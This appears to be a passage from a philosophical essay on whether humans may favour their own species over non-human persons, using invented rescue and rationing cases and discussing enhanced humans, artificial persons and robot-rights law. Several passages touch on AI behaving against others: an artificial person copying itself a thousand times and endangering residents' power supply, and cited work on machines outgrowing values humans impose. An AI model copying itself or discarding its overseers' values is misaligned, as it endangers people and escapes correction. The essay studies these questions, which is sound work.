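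In the reverse case, the accident leaves the humans' tank with 3,200 litres, enough for 800 of them, while the other village still has the 400 litres it needs. Seizing that water would save a hundred humans and kill a hundred of their neighbours, and the humans are not entitled to do it. They may ask for water, trade for it or offer to pump more from somewhere else, but their neighbours are entitled to refuse, as the humans were when the positions were reversed.

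Finally, suppose there are 10 litres for everyone, and thirty of the non-humans arm themselves and try to take control of the shared reservoir. The humans may stop them, but if locking a gate is enough, they must do that. They may shoot only if nothing else will prevent the attackers from cutting off the humans' water. The other seventy villagers, some of them children, have attacked nobody and keep their rights to 10 litres. If the humans had started the conflict by taking the whole reservoir, the thirty would be defending themselves and the humans would have no right to shoot back.

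### Too narrow?

A critic could say that humans may favor their own kind to break a tie, even when there is no emergency. Two strangers at a picnic, one human and one not, both want the last sandwich, and the host gives it to the human because she feels closer to him. Her choice threatens no one's basic goods, so a rule that forbids it unless the human race is in danger seems absurdly strict.

The objection is fair about small favours, such as giving someone the last sandwich. People should use species to decide who gets something important only when their community's survival depends on it, but they may do small favours for whomever they like, provided these do not add up to exclusion. A non-human who never got the last sandwich, a seat on the bus or a reply to a letter would have a serious complaint.

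The rower's choice is also a tie, but a life is at stake. By going to the man because he is human, she takes away the visitor's even chance of living. The self-preservation argument doesn't permit this, since her town is safe. Anyone who thinks she may do it needs a different justification, which the argument doesn't rule out. Parents may favour their children even when no community is under threat, so survival is not the only thing that can justify partiality.

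### Too wide?

The opposite worry is that people use talk of survival to excuse terrible things. Governments have often described a minority as a mortal danger shortly before attacking it. Williams respected group loyalty but warned that its champions often resort to coercive rhetoric, lies about differences and violence.

The permission does not extend to killing innocents. In the hardest version of the water example, the humans' tank runs dry and all 900 will die. The neighbours' 400 litres would keep a hundred humans alive, enough for the village to survive. Walzer's reasoning might allow the humans to take the water if they admitted that it was a crime. The restricted permission does not allow this, even though the human village will disappear. Many people will find this hard to accept, and some would steal the water and ask to be forgiven. But a rule that allowed the theft would also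 let the non-humans kill a hundred humans if their own tank ran dry.

Invented emergencies need a different answer, because a government that lies about the threat will also claim to have met every condition. Whoever declares the emergency should have to prove it, and people who don't benefit from it should be able to check the evidence. The permission to put humans first should end when the danger does, as Walzer thought the case for bombing German cities had ended well before the war was over. These safeguards won't stop a determined liar, but no moral principle can, including self-defence.

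### Or idle?

The last objection is that the argument doesn't depend on species. Suppose the 1,000 people in the water example merge their villages into one town. If 200 human raiders attack it, the town's 900 humans may fight alongside their 100 non-human neighbours and defend them. The community's survival now justifies putting some non-humans before some humans. The argument therefore seems to permit loyalty to a community, and preference for humans only when that community is human.

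This is correct, and a defender of communal self-preservation should admit it. She can still point out that species sometimes determines who is in danger. If an invader hunted only humans, humans across the world would share a threat, and they could organise *as humans* to meet it. A persecuted religious minority may do the same, even if its members disagree about everything else. In both cases the attacker has singled out the group, which gives its members a new reason to stand together.

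But that reason comes from the danger they share. If the invader also hunted a non-human who had sheltered humans, that non-human would have the same claim to the group's protection as any human in it. A human who helped the invader would be an attacker, and the others could use force to stop him.

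## How would the condition apply to enhanced humans, artificial persons and the law?

The visitor from another planet is clearly not human, but people may be less sure about their own descendants. Suppose families in the rower's town begin altering their children's genes. After ten generations, the altered people live for three hundred years, remember everything they read and can no longer have children with unaltered humans. By one common biological test, that last change makes them a new species. They still live in the same streets as their unaltered cousins and pay for the same lifeboat.

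Anyone who favours humans as such has to decide whether enhanced people are still human. Someone who would put her community first only when its survival required it doesn't have to decide that, but she does need to know who belongs to the community.

### What do we owe the gods?

Savulescu considers such descendants in an essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" According to Grau, he argues that humans have duties to radically enhanced people and to posthumans, because moral standing depends on being a person, not on being human. They would therefore lose nothing that matters morally when they could no longer interbreed with everyone else.

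Gewirth's theory supports the same conclusion, because the altered people act for purposes. It also implies that they gain no rights by being cleverer, so humans owe the gods exactly what they owe each other. Francis Fukuyama, an American political theorist, feared in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that biotechnology could produce one class of people born to ride and another born to carry them. A theory in which rights grew with ability might justify that division.

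Even if both survivors have equal rights, the rower may be unsure whom to save. Suppose one is an unaltered man with forty years left and the other an altered woman with two hundred and forty. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, make a similar comparison between a woman of eighty with ten years to live and an artificial twin with a thousand. They think the twin's death is arguably the greater tragedy. But if rescuers always saved whoever would live longer, they would almost never choose an unaltered human over an altered or artificial person.

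An unaltered human doesn't need a preference for her own kind to protect her against this. Both survivors need their lives equally, however long each would go on living, so Gewirth's ranking of goods puts neither first, and a coin toss would respect that equality.

### Ancestry, species or a shared life

Loyalty based on ancestry includes the altered people, who are more closely related to the townspeople than most humans are, but loyalty based on biological species excludes them.

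The everyday idea of a human being gives a less certain answer. Grau thinks people would go on regarding neighbours made of silicon as human. The philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell would say instead that such a society contained more than one species of person, and Grau doubts that much depends on which description is better. The choice doesn't affect the neighbours' moral status, because both descriptions make them persons, but it does matter for partiality. If "he's human" is a reason to save someone, whether the altered woman is saved from drowning could depend on whether she counts as human.

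Patrone (*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, 2013) defends Williams against Savulescu and tries to explain why supporters of genetic enhancement find views like Williams's so misguided. Those supporters usually take "human" to mean a member of *Homo sapiens*. A preference for humans in that sense would require the rower to leave the altered woman behind because her chromosomes had changed, though a preference for humans in the everyday sense might not.

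The shared history that Pugh and colleagues appeal to seems to include the altered people. They inherited it from the same great-grandparents as their cousins did, and it is hard to see how changing their genes could remove them from it. A shared life would also include them, unless they moved away and cut themselves off. Of these grounds, only biological species gives the rower a clear reason to exclude them, and it is the hardest to defend.

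Someone may still have reasons not to create altered people. Pugh and colleagues discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping existing valuable things even when something better could replace them. For example, a family may keep a battered dining table because of the conversations they have had there. Cohen thought humans could feel similarly about human nature. He would not want to engineer away all of people's bad traits, such as envy, partly because those traits belong to creatures who "are us".

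Pugh and colleagues think that such reasons could at most limit enhancement. Longer life, for example, preserves much of what people value about being human. They also mention an argument by Savulescu and Ingmar Persson that technology increasingly allows a small group to destroy humanity, and that altering people's moral dispositions may be the only way to prevent this. If that were true, concern for humanity's survival would be a reason to change human nature.

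Once the altered people exist, Cohen's bias gives nobody a reason to treat them as inferiors. Similarly, a couple may decide against having a third child because they like their family as it is, but if the child is born, they must not feed it last.

### A person without feelings?

Artificial persons could live in the rower's town without sharing any ancestors with her, and perhaps without feeling anything. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system with no feelings could still be a person in the political sense defined by the philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, people are full and equal members of society if they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, which enables them to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life.

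Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, which means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A neighbour who keeps agreements and pursues sensible long-term plans can cooperate whether or not there is anything it is like to be that neighbour. They also argue that requiring sentience has unacceptable results wherever one sets the requirement:

- If a person must be about as sentient as a human, a being with both moral powers that could suffer slightly less than humans would be no more a person than a rock is.
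- If personhood comes in degrees that match sentience, society becomes a caste system. A human who could barely feel pleasure or pain would belong to a lower caste.
- If candidates must prove that they are sentient, humans demand evidence that they cannot supply about themselves.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's case is strongest when applied to what a state may do. Rawls thought that a state should not base people's basic standing on theories of mind that reasonable citizens dispute. But the rower isn't a state, so she may ask what a being that feels nothing would lose by drowning. "Its plans" is a less satisfying answer than "its life and everything it enjoys". Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would reply that plans matter because a rational being has chosen them, not because of how it feels to carry them out. People who think that only experience can make a life go well or badly will not accept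 this.

It is also uncertain whether such a system would hold generic rights. Beyleveld requires an agent to *feel* that it is the cause of what it does. Taken literally, this seems to exclude a system without feelings. But if the system behaved like an agent in every respect, precautionary reasoning would still require the rower to treat it as one.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe today's AI systems are persons. They doubt that the kind of neural network behind these systems could ever have the two moral powers by itself, and they think the software now built around it for memory, planning and tools is not enough. The powers must also be stable and lasting. A program that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but it could hardly have a conception of a good life. They expect artificial persons to exist only if engineers deliberately design systems with these powers.

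### Different needs or a preference for humans?

Even if artificial persons were equals, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would not simply extend human rights to them, because people worked out those rights for beings who are mortal, have one body each and are roughly equal in power. Rawls thought people need rules of justice partly because they can all hurt one another and must share limited resources. An artificial person might run on electricity, think much faster than any human and survive indefinitely, and it might not need human cooperation at all.

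Copying causes more trouble. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an artificial person that splits into a million, each of whom claims unemployment benefit. The next day they all vote for the same candidate, and the day after that they merge back into one individual, who has a million benefit payments. The principle of "one person, one vote" does not determine how many votes that individual should have had.

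A mixed society would therefore have to treat humans and artificial persons differently in some ways, but this need not mean that it prefers humans. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) makes a similar point about engineered mice. Compassion may require people to treat them differently from ordinary mice, but both have the same status because both are owed compassion.

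One way to detect a hidden preference is to ask whether a rule would also apply to a human with the same feature. Suppose an artificial person falls off the ferry, and a complete copy of its mind from that morning is safe on shore. The rower may have good reason to save the man first, because he would lose his life, while the artificial person might lose only the hours since the copy was made. If the man had the copy and the artificial person did not, she should save the artificial person first. A rule that made all the copies someone had created since the last election share one vote would also pass this test, because it would bind a human who learned to copy herself. A rule that barred all artificial persons from voting would fail, because it would not bar humans with the same features.

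Rights to education can differ for the same reason. Grau cites Elizabeth Anderson's observation that a human child has a right to learn language but even the cleverest chimpanzee does not, because the child will need language to live among humans, while a chimpanzee can live well among chimpanzees without it. But the National Humanities Center also imagines chimpanzees enhanced until they are as rational and autonomous as adult humans. If those capacities are the basis of "human" rights, these chimpanzees have them too. One that grew up in the rower's town would presumably need language as much as her daughter does.

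The test can miss a disguised preference. Literacy tests for voters in the American South applied to everyone on paper, but officials used them to keep black citizens from voting. A legislature could similarly discriminate against artificial persons by basing a rule on a harmless feature that only they had. The legislature should therefore have to show that the feature causes a real problem and that no less restrictive rule would solve it.

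In this invented case, copying does cause a real problem. A town has 900 humans and 100 artificial persons. Each needs one unit of power a day to stay alive (the humans need it for clean water and heating), and the power station supplies 1,000 units a day. One artificial person then makes 1,000 copies of itself. The town now has enough power for only half of its 2,000 residents, so an equal lottery would leave about 450 humans alive instead of 900.

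The self-preservation condition would have allowed the town to restrict copying beforehand, because the threat is to life, a limit on copies is much milder than switching anyone off, and the limit could apply to humans as well. Once the copies exist, the town can't simply delete them, because each is a person who did not ask to be made. If they could merge again without anyone losing a life, the town could reasonably require that. Otherwise the town would have to return to a lottery, and the artificial person who caused the shortage would have less claim to a place than anyone else, including the other 99, who have done nothing wrong.

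### What makers owe, and what they may expect

Schwitzgebel and Garza think humans might owe some artificial beings more than they owe human strangers. They have in mind beings with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. Suppose someone builds such a robot for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, the owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot objects that it is as worthy of continued existence as its owner, who replies that it should be grateful for the two years it has had.

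Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son because they would rather buy a boat. The boy has had a happy life that he owes to his parents, but that doesn't entitle them to end it. Creating someone who needs you is a reason to look after them. A maker may also be able to choose how happy its creation will usually be, which adds a responsibility that few parents have had.

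This fits Gewirth's account of what parents owe their children, but it also means that having made someone can be a reason for partiality that competes with shared species. If the rower had built the artificial person in the water, her relationship to it would be far more definite than her relationship to a man she had never met, and she might have to save it first. If she had neither built nor bought one, she would have at most a citizen's share of responsibility for how her society treated the artificial persons it had made.

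Special duties of this kind also make mistakes about a machine's moral status more harmful. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a ferry passenger who saves a charming robot called ASIMO, which has no feelings, while a human stranger drowns. They recommend that engineers design machines so that people's emotional reactions match the machines' real status. Otherwise people could rescue an unfeeling machine with large eyes before an artificial person who looked like a filing cabinet.

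Artificial persons would also have duties. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, point out that if Gewirth's argument works for any being that acts for purposes and reasons, then the PGC binds an artificial agent as much as a human. They reject building intelligent machines as slaves and hope instead to make them safe by linking the machines' ethics to their ability to reason. A machine may outgrow values that humans impose on it, they argue, but it should only become more rational.

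If they are right about the PGC, an artificial person that let a man drown to save itself a trivial inconvenience would wrong him, just as the rower would wrong it by doing the same. But an agent can be bound by a rule and still break it, as human burglars do, and Gewirth never claimed that his argument would stop them. Kornai and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They ask whether the part of a machine that reasons from principles would control the part that pursues its goals, or the other way round, and propose experiments to find out. Any doubt about Gewirth's derivation is also a doubt about the plan, because a very rational machine might agree with his critics.

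Kornai and colleagues also doubt that every detail of human rules would suit artificial agents. Strict protection against murder, for instance, may matter less to beings that can restart from a copy. This supports Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view that equals may need different rights. But it would be dangerous for an artificial agent to assume that humans care as little about being killed as it does.

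### Would rights for others weaken human rights?

Even people who would treat the visitor fairly may worry about changing the law for its sake. *Robot Rights without Human Frights* (Fasel 2025) discusses the concern that granting rights to intelligent robots could erode the rights and status of humans. Fasel thinks this fear is justified and blames the usual practice of basing robots' rights on their individual characteristics.

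That practice could do harm. If a court gives a robot rights because it can reason, a lawyer in a later case may argue that a man with advanced dementia has fewer rights because he can't. Fasel proposes giving robots rights as members of a group, which he calls a "quasi species". A damaged robot could then keep its rights even if it no longer had the abilities typical of its kind, as the man with dementia keeps his.

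The proposal would protect the vulnerable members of each group, but it may be hard to say which group a robot belongs to. Two robots from the same factory could run different software, and an update might turn one of them into a person. If a robot's legal rights depended only on what is typical of its group, the one person among a thousand ordinary machines would have no rights.

In "Human Rights without Human Supremacism" (2018), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka criticises theorists who base human rights on a dignity that raises humans above animals. He thinks human rights do not need that basis. Rights, in his view, protect vulnerable beings with lives of their own, including many animals. He also argues that claims of human superiority are politically self-defeating, partly because psychologists have linked belief in a wide gap between humans and animals to contempt for immigrants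 and other human outsiders.

This evidence suggests that a sharp boundary around humanity may not protect all humans, since people can treat those they despise as if they were outside it. The evidence doesn't show that courts could safely adopt a test of rationality, and Kymlicka does not want one. He and Fasel both hope to protect humans who would fail such a test, but Fasel relies on group membership and Kymlicka on vulnerability. Kymlicka's approach covers newborn babies and hens more easily than an artificial person who feels nothing.

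The legal scholar Saskia Stucki goes further in *One Rights* (2023), arguing that the usual reasons for human rights, such as protecting basic interests, don't apply only to humans, and that human and animal rights support each other. Her argument favours species-neutral reasons for rights, but the law could still give hens and humans different rights, since some rights, such as freedom of the press, would be of no use to a hen.

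A legislature could avoid the danger Fasel describes by recognising two grounds for rights. One clause could grant them to every human, whatever their abilities, and another to every agent, whatever their species. The lawyer in the dementia case would then gain nothing by proving that the man couldn't reason, because the first clause would still protect him.

More right-holders would still mean more competition for hospital beds, court time and political influence. Similarly, when women gained the vote, each man's vote came to count for less, but men lost no right that they could fairly have kept for themselves.

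Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny legal personhood to AI systems. Such a bill can have a respectable purpose, such as stopping a company from blaming its software for harm the company caused. If today's systems are not persons, it also wrongs none of them. But a law that excluded every artificial being, whatever its abilities, would deny rights to any future artificial persons. A vague fear about human survival would not meet the self-preservation condition. In an actual shortage, the condition could support a law that let a town give its own residents priority when rationing power, and those residents might include the visitor and a few robots.

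### Four cases

The table compares four views of what humans may do. Strict impartiality gives everyone's claims equal weight, whatever their relationship to the person choosing. Pugh and colleagues sketch the relationship view, and they interpret Williams as allowing a preference for humans over equally capable members of other species. In the medicine case, a non-human person will die without the only dose, while a human would be ill for a month without it. In the last case, humans gradually die out because they have fewer children than their peaceful non-human neighbours. "Inferred" marks a verdict that follows, or seems to follow, from a view but that none of the view's defenders cited here has stated.

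| Case | Strict impartiality | Williams's view | Relationship view | Self-preservation condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rescue | Toss a coin (inferred) | Humans may save the human | Humans may save the human | No permission to prefer the human (inferred) |
| Scarce medicine | Treat the non-human (inferred) | Unclear, since the preference has no fixed weight (inferred) | Treat the non-human (inferred) | Treat the non-human (inferred) |
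| Unprovoked attack on humans | Stop the attackers, as one would stop human attackers (inferred) | Defend humanity | Defend the victims, mainly because they are persons (inferred) | Use necessary and proportionate force (inferred) |
| Peaceful replacement | No objection if nobody is wronged (inferred) | Loyalty is a reason to keep humanity going, but may not justify force (inferred) | A weak reason to keep humanity going, and no right to use force (inferred) | No right to use force (inferred) |

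These verdicts assume that the non-human is a stranger to the rower. If it is an artificial person she built, or her own altered granddaughter, a view based on relationships would probably imply that she should save the non-human and leave the man.
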